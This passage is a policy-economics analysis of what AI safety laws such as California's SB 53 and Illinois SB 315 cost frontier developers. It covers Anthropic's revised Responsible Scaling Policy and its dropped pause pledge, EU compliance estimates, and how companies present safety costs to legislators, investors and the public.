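CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments had by then also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, explained who could act as an auditor and protected confidential information. Anthropic was among those whose recommendations and requests led to the amendments, so it was supporting an audit whose terms it had helped to set.

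In September 2026, frontier developers promised outside audits in a voluntary accord with the White House. A shortage of qualified auditors would affect those audits too, but unlike in Illinois, a late audit would not miss a legal deadline.

| Proposal | Outside audit | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Yearly from 2026 | Anthropic worried about poor rules for auditors |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Yearly from 2030, removed in September | Doubts about whether enough auditors would exist |
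| RAISE, 2025 | Yearly, removed in later negotiations | Rinehart saw overlap with the safety standard |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Yearly from 2028 | NetChoice called it impossible, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill |
| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary | Developers agreed to it |

None of these reactions includes a figure for the auditor's fee. A $1 million audit would cost a company at the Illinois revenue threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue, and the largest developers a much smaller share, so the fee is unlikely to be the main reason developers resist audits. They may care more about what the auditor finds, because a report that a developer broke its own framework could help the state fine it.

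OpenAI and Anthropic also supported two California bills on independent checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. In 2025, the Assembly committee had mentioned AB 1405 as another bill that raised doubts about whether there would be enough auditors.

### The cost of a patchwork

Companies often say that a "patchwork" of state laws would cost them more than one national law. How much more depends on how much the state laws differ.

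Suppose a developer needs 1,000 hours to write a safety framework for one state. If a second state accepts the same document, the developer might spend 50 more hours on registration and filing. If the second state requires a completely different framework, the developer could spend another 1,000. Across ten states, the total would be 1,450 hours if they all accept the same document, but could reach 10,000 if each has different requirements.

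Some differences between state laws add little to the cost of compliance. In 2025, SB 53 generally gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while RAISE gave them 72 hours. A developer could have met both deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours, so its cost would have depended on the strictest state rather than on the number of states. Two contradictory laws would be much more expensive to comply with, because no single procedure could satisfy both.

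Law firms disagree about whether the Illinois law adds to the patchwork of state AI laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it does. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the three states have "effectively created a national compliance standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two states' laws.

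The second view fits the shared duties better, because a company can reuse most of its work on a framework when the definitions match. The Illinois audit is a new cost, but it comes from one state's stricter rule rather than from a conflict between states. The Illinois law also stops cities and counties from adding their own AI rules, as SB 53 does for frontier models.

Lehane did not measure the cost of duplication in his letter. Rinehart's estimates of hours allow a rough calculation, although they are speculative and were made for an early version of RAISE. If each of the three states required all of the first-year work separately, a developer would need about 3,200 to 8,400 hours, or two to four full-time employees. If all 50 states did, it would need roughly 27 to 70 employees. Seventy employees would be a serious expense, but that is less than half of the 150 engineers that Anthropic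 moved to security, reliability and privacy in 2026. The current laws are much more alike than this calculation assumes.

A strict national law would remove the duplication too, so the patchwork argument doesn't by itself favour weak rules. Anthropic wanted a federal standard but endorsed SB 53 because it did not want to wait for Congress. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, having already said during the fight over SB 1047 that it preferred federal regulation. In June, two members of Congress had released a draft bill that would override state AI laws, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. A national law would save developers the most if it replaced the state laws, and its contents would determine how much safety work they still had to do.

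### Complying with SB 53

Shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published the framework that the law required and described much of it as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The framework covers risks from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and explains how the company protects its model weights and responds to incidents. That description supports Anthropic's earlier claim that the law would add little, although the company did not say how many hours or employees the work took.

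Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that can go beyond the law. Maintaining two documents takes more work than maintaining one, but it may limit the company's liability. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for failing to follow its legal framework, so a company that put its most ambitious promises there would risk a fine whenever it fell short of one.

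From January 2027, the law requires the state's emergency office to publish a yearly summary of the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General to publish one of whistleblower reports. Neither summary has to include what developers spent on compliance.

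## When a pledge claim and a lobbying claim contradict each other

California does not require developers to disclose what SB 53 costs them, so outsiders can't compare a company's predictions with what it paid. They can still check whether a company's warning about a law is consistent with what it says about its own safety work, but they need to know how much the law would add to the company's existing costs.

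### What makes up the extra cost

For a single developer, the extra cost of a law has four parts:

> extra cost = (required measures − measures already taken) + cost of proving compliance + expected liability + value of the lost freedom to change course

The part in brackets is the safety work, such as testing models and protecting their weights. It includes opportunity cost, so a test that delays a launch by a month costs more than the testers' wages. The subtraction must be done separately for each safety measure. Suppose a law requires $20 million of testing and $20 million of security, and a developer already spends $50 million on testing and nothing on security. The law adds $20 million to its costs, because the extra testing does not protect the weights from theft. The EU's 2021 cost study made a rough version of this subtraction when it applied a discount for existing practice.

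Proving compliance with a law requires audits, records, reports to the state and lawyers' time. A developer that tests a model thoroughly but keeps only informal notes would have to turn those notes into records that an official or an auditor can check.

Expected liability covers only the fines, damages and court orders that the law adds, so it excludes lawsuits that victims could already bring against a developer under tort law.

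The last part, the lost freedom to change the rule, is the hardest to estimate. A company can rewrite its own pledge at any time, but it has to obey a law until legislators or regulators change it. Suppose a required test costs $6 million a year and there is a 25% chance that it proves useless. If it does, a developer with only a pledge would drop the test, while a developer under the law would have to keep paying for it. The lost freedom therefore has an expected cost of $1.5 million for each year the rule stays in force.

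### When the two claims conflict

A developer may tell the public that it already takes certain safety measures while telling legislators that a law requiring them would be a heavy burden. If it keeps its pledge and the law requires nothing more, the first part of the formula is close to zero, so the heavy burden must come from proof, liability or lost freedom. Otherwise, the developer is talking about costs to other firms, or it has not kept its pledge.

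The two claims therefore contradict each other only if all of these are true:

- Both claims are about the same company's costs.
- The law requires little or nothing beyond the pledge.
- The developer is keeping the pledge.
- Proof, liability and lost freedom together cost too little to justify the warning.

A trade group's lobbying claim often doesn't contradict a company's pledge, because the group speaks for many companies and for startups that never made a pledge. SB 1047's requirements for audits, customer checks and full shutdown capability had no close counterparts in the pledges, so lobbying claims about those requirements didn't contradict the pledges either.

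If the company isn't keeping its pledge, the two claims no longer contradict each other. Its warning to legislators may be accurate, but its statement to the public was misleading. Reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team got far less than the 20% of computing power it was promised are a reason not to assume that developers keep their pledges.

The fourth point needs a number, and most of the letters about SB 1047 didn't include one. Nobody can disprove a claim of "high compliance costs" without knowing what amount the writer considers high.

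### Two developers under the same law

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two developers, Alder and Birch, both pledge safety measures that cost $40 million a year. Alder spends the full amount, while Birch spends $10 million. A new law then requires the same measures, with a fine of up to $10 million for violations.

| Yearly cost of the law | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Required measures | $40 million | $40 million |
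| Measures already taken | $40 million | $10 million |
| New safety work | $0 | $30 million |
| Proving compliance | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected liability | $0.2 million (2% chance of the fine) | $1 million (10% chance) |
| Lost freedom to change course | $1.5 million | $0 |
| Extra cost | $3.7 million | $33 million |

Alder already runs the $6 million test described above, and what it loses is the freedom to stop if the test proves useless. Birch has never run the test, so the test's full cost is already included in Birch's $30 million of new safety work, and adding it again would count it twice.

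If both companies told legislators that the law would cost them at least $30 million a year, only Birch would be right. But an itemised estimate from Birch would show that it had been spending a quarter of what its pledge required. Legislators who want to know whether a company has kept its pledge should therefore ask for an itemised estimate.

Alder's claim could still be true if the law exposed Alder to losses much larger than a fine. Expected liability would have to make up $26.5 million of the $30 million, and a $10 million fine is too small to account for that, even if the fine is certain. But if the law also lets victims sue for unlimited damages, and Alder fears a judgment of $5 billion, a yearly chance of about 0.5% of that judgment would be enough.

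### Why a law can cost more than a kept pledge

Open-ended liability is therefore one of the developers' better arguments. Nobody has good data on how often a frontier model will cause a $5 billion disaster, so an honest company and an honest critic could easily disagree by a factor of ten. Expected liability depends heavily on that estimate. At a yearly chance of 0.05%, Alder's expected liability would be only $2.5 million.

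The argument weakens if the company could already lose such a lawsuit. If Alder faced a 0.4% chance of the judgment under existing tort law and the new law raised it to 0.5%, the law would add $5 million in expected liability, not $25 million. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about this in their letters on SB 1047.

Developers also argue that rules written early may be wrong, and Anthropic's experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy supports this. Anthropic (2026) reported that it reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and found several small violations, including a round of model evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve the tests, and it changed the interval to six months so that they wouldn't have to rush. If the three-month deadline had been law, Anthropic would have had to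 choose between worse tests and a violation.

The policy may also have skewed the company's security priorities. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder for a thief to copy a model's weights. Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of the policy, considered these limits a reasonable bet. But he worried that the company had neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

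If a company can write a poor rule for itself, a regulator that knows less about the company's systems can too, and will probably take longer to fix it. Still, these examples involve a late test and some misdirected engineering, which suggests that the freedom to change course has only modest value for most safety measures. A promise to stop developing models is different, because a developer that kept it could lose most of its business.

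### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, set out safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains this promise. It separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company replaced some of the old promises with published safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments, and with regular reports on its models' risks.

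*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the change kept Anthropic's existing protections and weakened only its commitment to stronger ones in the future. For example, protection against theft of model weights by hostile states became an industry recommendation.

Anthropic's explanation also separates the cost of the early safeguard levels from the cost of later ones. It said it had put its current safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that the next levels might be impossible without help from others, such as a security standard that the think tank RAND considered not currently possible. The "reasonable burden" that Anthropic described to California in 2024 was therefore the cost of the early levels only.

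Karnofsky was more specific about the risk to the company. He wrote that its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar extent. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company".

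Suppose, using invented figures, that a long pause would cost a developer $10 billion and the developer sees a 20% chance of having to pause. Its promise to pause then has an expected cost of $2 billion. If the developer would rather not pause, the freedom to drop the promise is worth the same amount. Every other cost in the Alder and Birch example is tiny by comparison.

So the ability to revise a pledge is valuable, and Anthropic revised its pledge before it had to carry out the most expensive part. Karnofsky denied that rising risk or a recent loss of hope for regulation had prompted the change. He had been pushing for it for about a year and said its main purpose was to fix design flaws.

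One of those flaws would also matter in a law. Because crossing a threshold could force a pause, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models had not crossed it. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable judgments, but Williams and Freund agree that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. A law with the same kind of trigger would give every developer that reason, unless someone else measured whether its models had crossed the threshold.

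### The critics' reply

Critics answered that a promise means little if the company can drop it when keeping it becomes expensive. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Shakeel Hashim thought "will not" was more accurate than the new policy's "cannot". He accepted Anthropic's logic on its own terms, but concluded that voluntary commitments don't work.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had announced the change openly and before it was forced to choose, but he thought the company had broken promises that people relied on. He quoted another critic, Oliver Habryka, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the company had benefited from this belief because it made working there easier to defend.

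Anthropic's written policy was less firm than that. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, the company could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong argued that the condition that mattered most in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea.

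The example above supports the critics. Dropping the promise saves the developer an expected $2 billion, which the public thought the developer had promised to give up for the sake of caution. A company can argue that a law is expensive because it takes away the freedom to change course. This argument can clear the company of contradicting itself about cost, but only by admitting that the pledge was weak. The more money that freedom saves the company, the weaker its pledge was in the situations where keeping it would have hurt.

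Karnofsky accepted much of this. He did not believe any frontier company would pause for long because of a policy like Anthropic's. He also acknowledged that regulators might now dismiss the companies' safety recommendations as "cheap talk", but he preferred that to a promise that gave them a false picture.

A second consideration limits how much of this cost a company can blame on a law. Anthropic dropped its pledge mainly because its rivals had not made the same one. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Transformer that if the company stopped training while others went ahead, it would lose its credibility to talk about risks. Anthropic promised to keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead, which also suggests that the threat from rivals was the main problem.

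A law that applies to every frontier developer removes much of that threat, because Anthropic loses less ground by pausing if its competitors have to pause under the same conditions. A developer therefore can't count the full value of being able to abandon a pledge as a burden of the law. It can count the risk that the rule is wrong and the risk of losing ground to developers the law doesn't reach, such as those in other countries.

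Anthropic similarly says in its new policy that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers. Williams and Freund argue that, by this logic, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation. By November 2026, Amodei was calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

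In the same essay, he announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next flagship model. He also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model for AI research. No pledge required any of this. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit, and the delay shows that it was willing to do so at some cost. But it also chose the length of the delay, which a strict rule would not have allowed.

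Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly". Amodei called the delays costly but gave no amount, and six weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

### What testing and paperwork might cost

Liability and lost freedom are hard to estimate, so it helps to know how large the other two parts of the cost are. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the non-profit The Future Society, is one of the few attempts to calculate this for general-purpose models. It estimates that complying with the rules would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model.

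It sorted models by the number of computing operations used to train them. For the smallest class, at 10^24 operations, it assumed a total investment of about €60.7 million. Complying would involve three costs.

Internal testing came to €362,500, which would pay five people for three months. Three would be operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year each, and two would be specialists on about €425,000 each, the highest salary The Future Society found in an Anthropic job advertisement. These five would be in addition to developers' existing testing teams.

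The Future Society estimated that external testing would cost an average of €101,162. One outside evaluation would take a month and cost about €92,000, including ten days of expert work at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000 and the developer's staff time. The average is 10% higher because The Future Society assumed that 10% of models would fail and need a second evaluation.

The Future Society put the cost of documentation and a quality management system at €360,000. It took most of this from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated that a quality management system would cost roughly €330,000.

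| | Smallest class (10^24 operations) | Largest class (10^26 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Internal testing | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External testing | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of investment, including compliance | 1.34% | 0.07% |

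The percentage falls because the investment grows much faster than the compliance cost. Training a model in the largest class takes 100 times as much computation, but The Future Society assumed that internal testing would take less than twice as long. It expected outside evaluations of these models to take three months and 90% of first attempts to fail. Even so, the total compliance cost rises by only about 70%.

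More than half of each total goes to external testing and documentation, which mostly serve to prove compliance. A developer in the smallest class that already did all the internal testing would save €362,500 but still pay about €461,000, or 0.75% of its investment. For a developer that keeps its pledges, this remaining cost is more relevant than the full total.

The estimate has several weaknesses. The Future Society based it on the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which differed from the final law, and on the models of 2023, when no private company had trained a model in the largest class. It called its method "back-of-the-envelope". It also favored a particular outcome, using the results to recommend stricter rules than EU negotiators were considering.

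The investment figures also make the percentages look small, partly because they include the price of chips that a developer can reuse for its next model. In the smallest class, €41.4 million of the €60.7 million investment is a year of wages, which The Future Society estimated from half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs. A startup with a team a tenth of that size would invest about €23.4 million, and the same compliance work would cost 3.4% of that instead of 1.34%.

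The most important omission from The Future Society's estimate is liability. The final Act allows a €300 million fine for a developer with €10 billion in turnover. If the developer saw a 10% chance of that fine, its expected liability would be €30 million, about 21 times the whole estimate for a model in the largest class. Adding it would raise the cost from 0.07% of the investment to about 1.6%. The estimate also leaves out sales lost while a developer waits for test results, and the value of being able to change course.

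The Future Society's estimate is therefore evidence against a frontier developer's claim that testing and paperwork alone would be a heavy burden. This would hold even if the estimate were ten times too low for the largest models. The estimate doesn't address developers' worries about lawsuits.

### Can official cost estimates be trusted?

Governments publish estimates of how many hours companies will need to comply with new rules. Will Rinehart, the critic of the RAISE Act at the American Enterprise Institute, suspected that these were too low. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (March 2025), he compared three of them with estimates from language models. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours each rule would take.

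Two of the three rules were California privacy regulations that apply to ordinary businesses, one on assessing the risks of handling personal data and one on automated decisions. The third is the closest to the laws on frontier developers, because it was a federal proposal that would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

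| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reports on large models | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concluded that the language models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the official sources. That overstates his results for the first year. ChatGPT's estimate for the federal rule was lower than the official one, and Grok's was only 14% higher. His conclusion better fits the later years in California, where all three models' estimates of the work required were much higher than the state's.

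The official figure for the federal rule is also less precise than it looks. The Commerce Department estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If only five companies had to report, each would need 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's estimate.

Trade groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cited the head of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who thought the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, the lower amount would buy almost 5,700 hours of work, 17 times the official figure.

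None of these numbers comes from a company that had complied and counted its hours, so the comparison shows that the forecasts disagree but not which ones are right. Rinehart himself called all the estimates "heroic". Still, there are good reasons to doubt the official ones. He cited a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, which found that one federal estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because those errors go in both directions, they don't support adding a standard correction to every official estimate.

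The disagreement hardly matters for a frontier developer. Claude gave the highest of the language models' estimates for the federal rule, 1,140 hours, which would cost about $115,000 at the same hourly rate for lawyers. That is roughly 0.1% of SB 1047's training-cost threshold of $100 million. The federal rule only required reports, so the estimate covers proof of compliance and no new safety work.

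Rinehart later estimated that RAISE, a broader law, would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year. The Future Society's estimate of five people working for three months comes to about 2,500 hours, if each works 2,000 hours a year. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same tasks, since The Future Society's is only for internal testing. But although Rinehart is a critic of regulation and The Future Society wanted more of it, both estimates come to less than two full-time employees for a year.

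## How each audience pushes the stated cost up or down

Beyond testing and paperwork, most of a law's burden on a developer is liability, delay and lost freedom, which outsiders can't measure. A company is therefore largely free to choose which costs to mention and how large to make them sound, and the most useful choice depends on the audience.

### The public and the company's own staff

A developer wants the public and its employees to believe that it takes danger seriously. Stating a high cost helps, because people tend to trust a promise more if keeping it requires a sacrifice. Leike's remark that 20% of OpenAI's compute was "not a small amount" appealed to this tendency.

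The economist Michael Spence worked out when the instinct is right in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can't see which applicants are productive, but they can see who has a degree. Spence assumed that studying costs productive people less because they find it easier. If a degree raises pay by more than it costs a productive person, but by less than it costs anyone else, only productive people will get one. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of productivity, even if the course teaches nothing useful.

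A safety programme can work like the degree. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $50 million a year to a developer because it attracts researchers and reassures customers, and a convincing programme costs $70 million a year. A developer that cares about safety might value the programme's results at $30 million, which brings its net cost down to $40 million and makes the programme worth running. A developer that doesn't care about safety would pay the full $70 million for a $50 million reputation, so it wouldn't run one. The programme is therefore a costly signal, meaning an action that shows a developer cares about safety because it would be too expensive for one that didn't.

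If the programme cost only $20 million, both developers would run it and the public would learn nothing about either. So a developer that wants the public's trust has a reason to choose expensive measures, or at least to describe them as expensive.

A developer can describe the costs of safety without paying them. Such a statement is cheap talk if the listener can't check it, however large the number in it. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured for safety research, but the promise could become a costly signal only when researchers received the chips. By most accounts, the Superalignment team got few of them.

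Amodei made a similar promise on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he committed the company to an actual cost when he announced the six-week delay to its next flagship model.

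The delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic cares about public safety if a careless company would have done the same. Anthropic wanted the time partly to protect its model weights better, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's announcement. Theft of the weights would damage Anthropic's business, so a company with no interest in public safety might also have accepted part of the delay.

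Anthropic's dispute with the US government is a stronger signal. The company would not agree to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company interested only in revenue would have had little reason to refuse, although the refusal may have pleased employees and some other customers.

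In a newer promise, Anthropic also plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand independent assessment of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Accenture will contribute another $1 billion.

That comes to $200 million a year, which is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), or about $184 million a day. The yearly cost is a little more than one day's revenue, and an investment may earn some of the money back. The money could still do a lot of good, since a shortage of qualified auditors was one of the main objections to the Illinois law.

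### Legislators

A developer wants legislators to believe that the extra cost of a bill is high if it opposes the bill and low if it supports it.

A developer that opposes a safety law has a reason to tell the public that it spends a lot on safety and to tell legislators that the law would cost it a lot. The two figures can imply different baselines, though they seem consistent because both make safety sound expensive.

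Suppose a law requires safety measures that cost $100 million a year. A developer has told the public that it already spends $90 million a year on those measures, but it tells legislators that the law would cost it $60 million more. If the first figure is right, the law adds $10 million of new safety work. The other $50 million has to come from proving compliance, expected liability and lost freedom in how it operates. If the developer can't account for that $50 million, at least one of its figures is wrong.

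The opponents of SB 1047 avoided this problem by giving no figure for what developers already spent or for what the bill would add.

A developer that supports a bill still wants the public to see its safety work as a serious expense, but it wants legislators to see the bill's extra cost as small. These claims are compatible because the more the developer already spends on safety, the less the bill adds to its costs. When Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it already did, it was both praising its own safety work and making the bill's extra cost look small.

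A supporter can also lower its own extra cost by helping to write the law. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic had been quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model's release if there was an imminent risk of the model killing more than 50 people. Lansing thinks Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation, and writes that it endorsed SB 53 but publicly opposed SB 1047. This account leaves out Anthropic's offer to support SB 1047 in return for amendments and its cautiously favourable view of the amended bill.

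Amodei's proposals of 30 November are a better test of whether Anthropic only supports laws that match what it already does.

| What Amodei wanted the law to require | What Anthropic did or planned on its own |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment of models in internal training and use, as well as before release | Had begun assessing internal risks |
| Evaluators with the same access as employees | Had given six outside researchers this access |
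| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to improve later ones | A 14-day trial |
| Power to block training or use when a model's abilities outrun its safeguards | The company decides for itself |

The first two rules would require little of Anthropic beyond what it already does. The waiting period would add 46 to 76 days for each model, during which Anthropic's researchers couldn't use their best new model to build the next one. According to InfoCom, Amodei also wanted developers to remain liable for harm under tort law even if they followed the new rules, and wanted states to be free to pass stricter ones. A company that only wanted to keep its own burden low would have proposed a 14-day wait, protection from lawsuits and a ban on stricter state laws.

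Proposing an expensive law costs much less than obeying one, though, because the law may not pass. If a rule that would cost a developer $1 billion has a 5% chance of passing Congress, proposing it has an expected cost of $50 million. Trump had already warned that strict rules could slow American progress in AI, so Amodei had reason to think such a law was unlikely to pass.

Supporting regulation also carries political risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in October that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company said it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. If Anthropic really expects this, its support for regulation is more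 credible, because it exposes the company to these risks even if Congress never passes the rules.

### Customers and investors

Customers want a product that works and doesn't cost too much. A developer can tell them that safety is part of the product's quality, as the White House signatories did when they linked red-teaming to successful products. The developer has little reason to say how much of the price goes toward safeguards.

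Anthropic obtained a "responsible AI" certificate after an independent audit, according to The Korea Times. Business customers might prefer a certified supplier, and the extra sales would then cover at least part of the audit's cost. A state-required audit might examine much more and lead to a fine, so a developer could sincerely regard the first audit as a selling point and the second as a burden.

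Investors care about profit, so a developer wants them to believe that safety won't reduce it much. But a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file an S-1, a prospectus that lists the risks to its business. The company has reason to state a higher cost in that list, because it is harder to sue over a risk it has warned about. It can therefore describe safety as good for business in the prospectus's opening letter and as a heavy expense in the list of risks.

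Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. OpenAI submitted one confidentially in June and said at the time that it had not decided when to list its shares, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its disclosure to investors, or 28%, to describe risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%. The difference may reflect more caution at Anthropic, but the two companies also face different risks because SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

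Anthropic told investors that rules it supports "could increase our compliance burdens" and slow its growth relative to competitors, according to Lansing. This passage is the closest to the subject of SB 1047 and SB 53.

The warning to investors is consistent with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, because the endorsement concerned one light law, while the warning covers any rule Anthropic might support in future, including the 60 to 90 days' wait that Amodei proposed a month later. The word "could" also makes the warning almost impossible to disprove. Anthropic gave no probability or amount, so the passage is useful as a list of what regulation might do to the company, but not as an estimate of the cost.

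Anthropic described the cost of failing at safety more vividly. It told investors that it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business, Boston 25 News reports.

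If investors believe that safety work can prevent expensive failures, it can look like a saving to them. Suppose withdrawing and retraining a model costs $1 billion, and the chance of having to do it is 10%. Tests that cut the chance to 5% save an expected $50 million per model. A developer that spends $30 million on these tests can truthfully describe the spending to the public as a sacrifice and to investors as a good investment.

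The S-1 also supports one of the developers' main arguments against SB 1047. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in it that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. A company can normally buy insurance to turn an uncertain liability into a fixed yearly premium. If it can't buy enough, it has to carry the risk itself, and a small chance of an enormous court judgment worries managers and shareholders more than its expected value suggests. Anthropic had a reason to stress this risk to investors, but it had taken a milder view of liability when addressing California's legislators, so the argument isn't just a lobbying tactic.

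A long pause would worry investors most. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Six weeks of that first-year spending is about $8 billion, so if a six-week pause left a tenth of the capacity idle, Anthropic would waste around $800 million. The real loss from its delay is probably smaller, because other research and paying customers can use the chips, as they did at OpenAI in August.

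These commitments give a company a reason to reassure investors that it won't slow down much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had done this by downplaying both the danger and its willingness to take on real costs for safety. He concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

Five weeks after the filing became public, Anthropic announced the six-week delay without waiting for its rivals. By then it had raised about $79 billion from the share sale. This timing fits the idea that a company talks less about expensive caution while it is selling shares. But Anthropic may not have decided on the delay until November, and Amodei had told the new shareholders on their first day that he would take as long as safety required.

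Anthropic warned investors that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny, and could impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". A developer might therefore prefer to publish no figures on safety costs. A detailed safety budget would also show legislators how much the company already does, which would make it harder for the company to argue later that a law would cost a lot.

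### Rivals

A developer may also support a law because the law would hurt its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as its rivals' costs rise by more. The rivals then charge higher prices or sell less, and the company gains customers or raises its own prices.

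A safety rule with fixed costs could leave a large developer better off. Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. That comes to 10 cents per subscription for a large developer that sells 100 million subscriptions, and $5 for a small one that sells 2 million. If the small developer has to raise its prices or close, the large one might be able to charge 50 cents more without losing customers. It would then earn an extra $50 million and be $40 million better off after paying for compliance.

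Andreessen Horowitz used the same reasoning when it complained about large companies with "armies" of lawyers. But if the theory explained the politics of SB 1047, the largest developers should have supported the bill.

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, partly because it exempted most small companies. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the small developer in the example would probably pay nothing and gain an advantage over the large one. SB 53 and the Illinois law similarly impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

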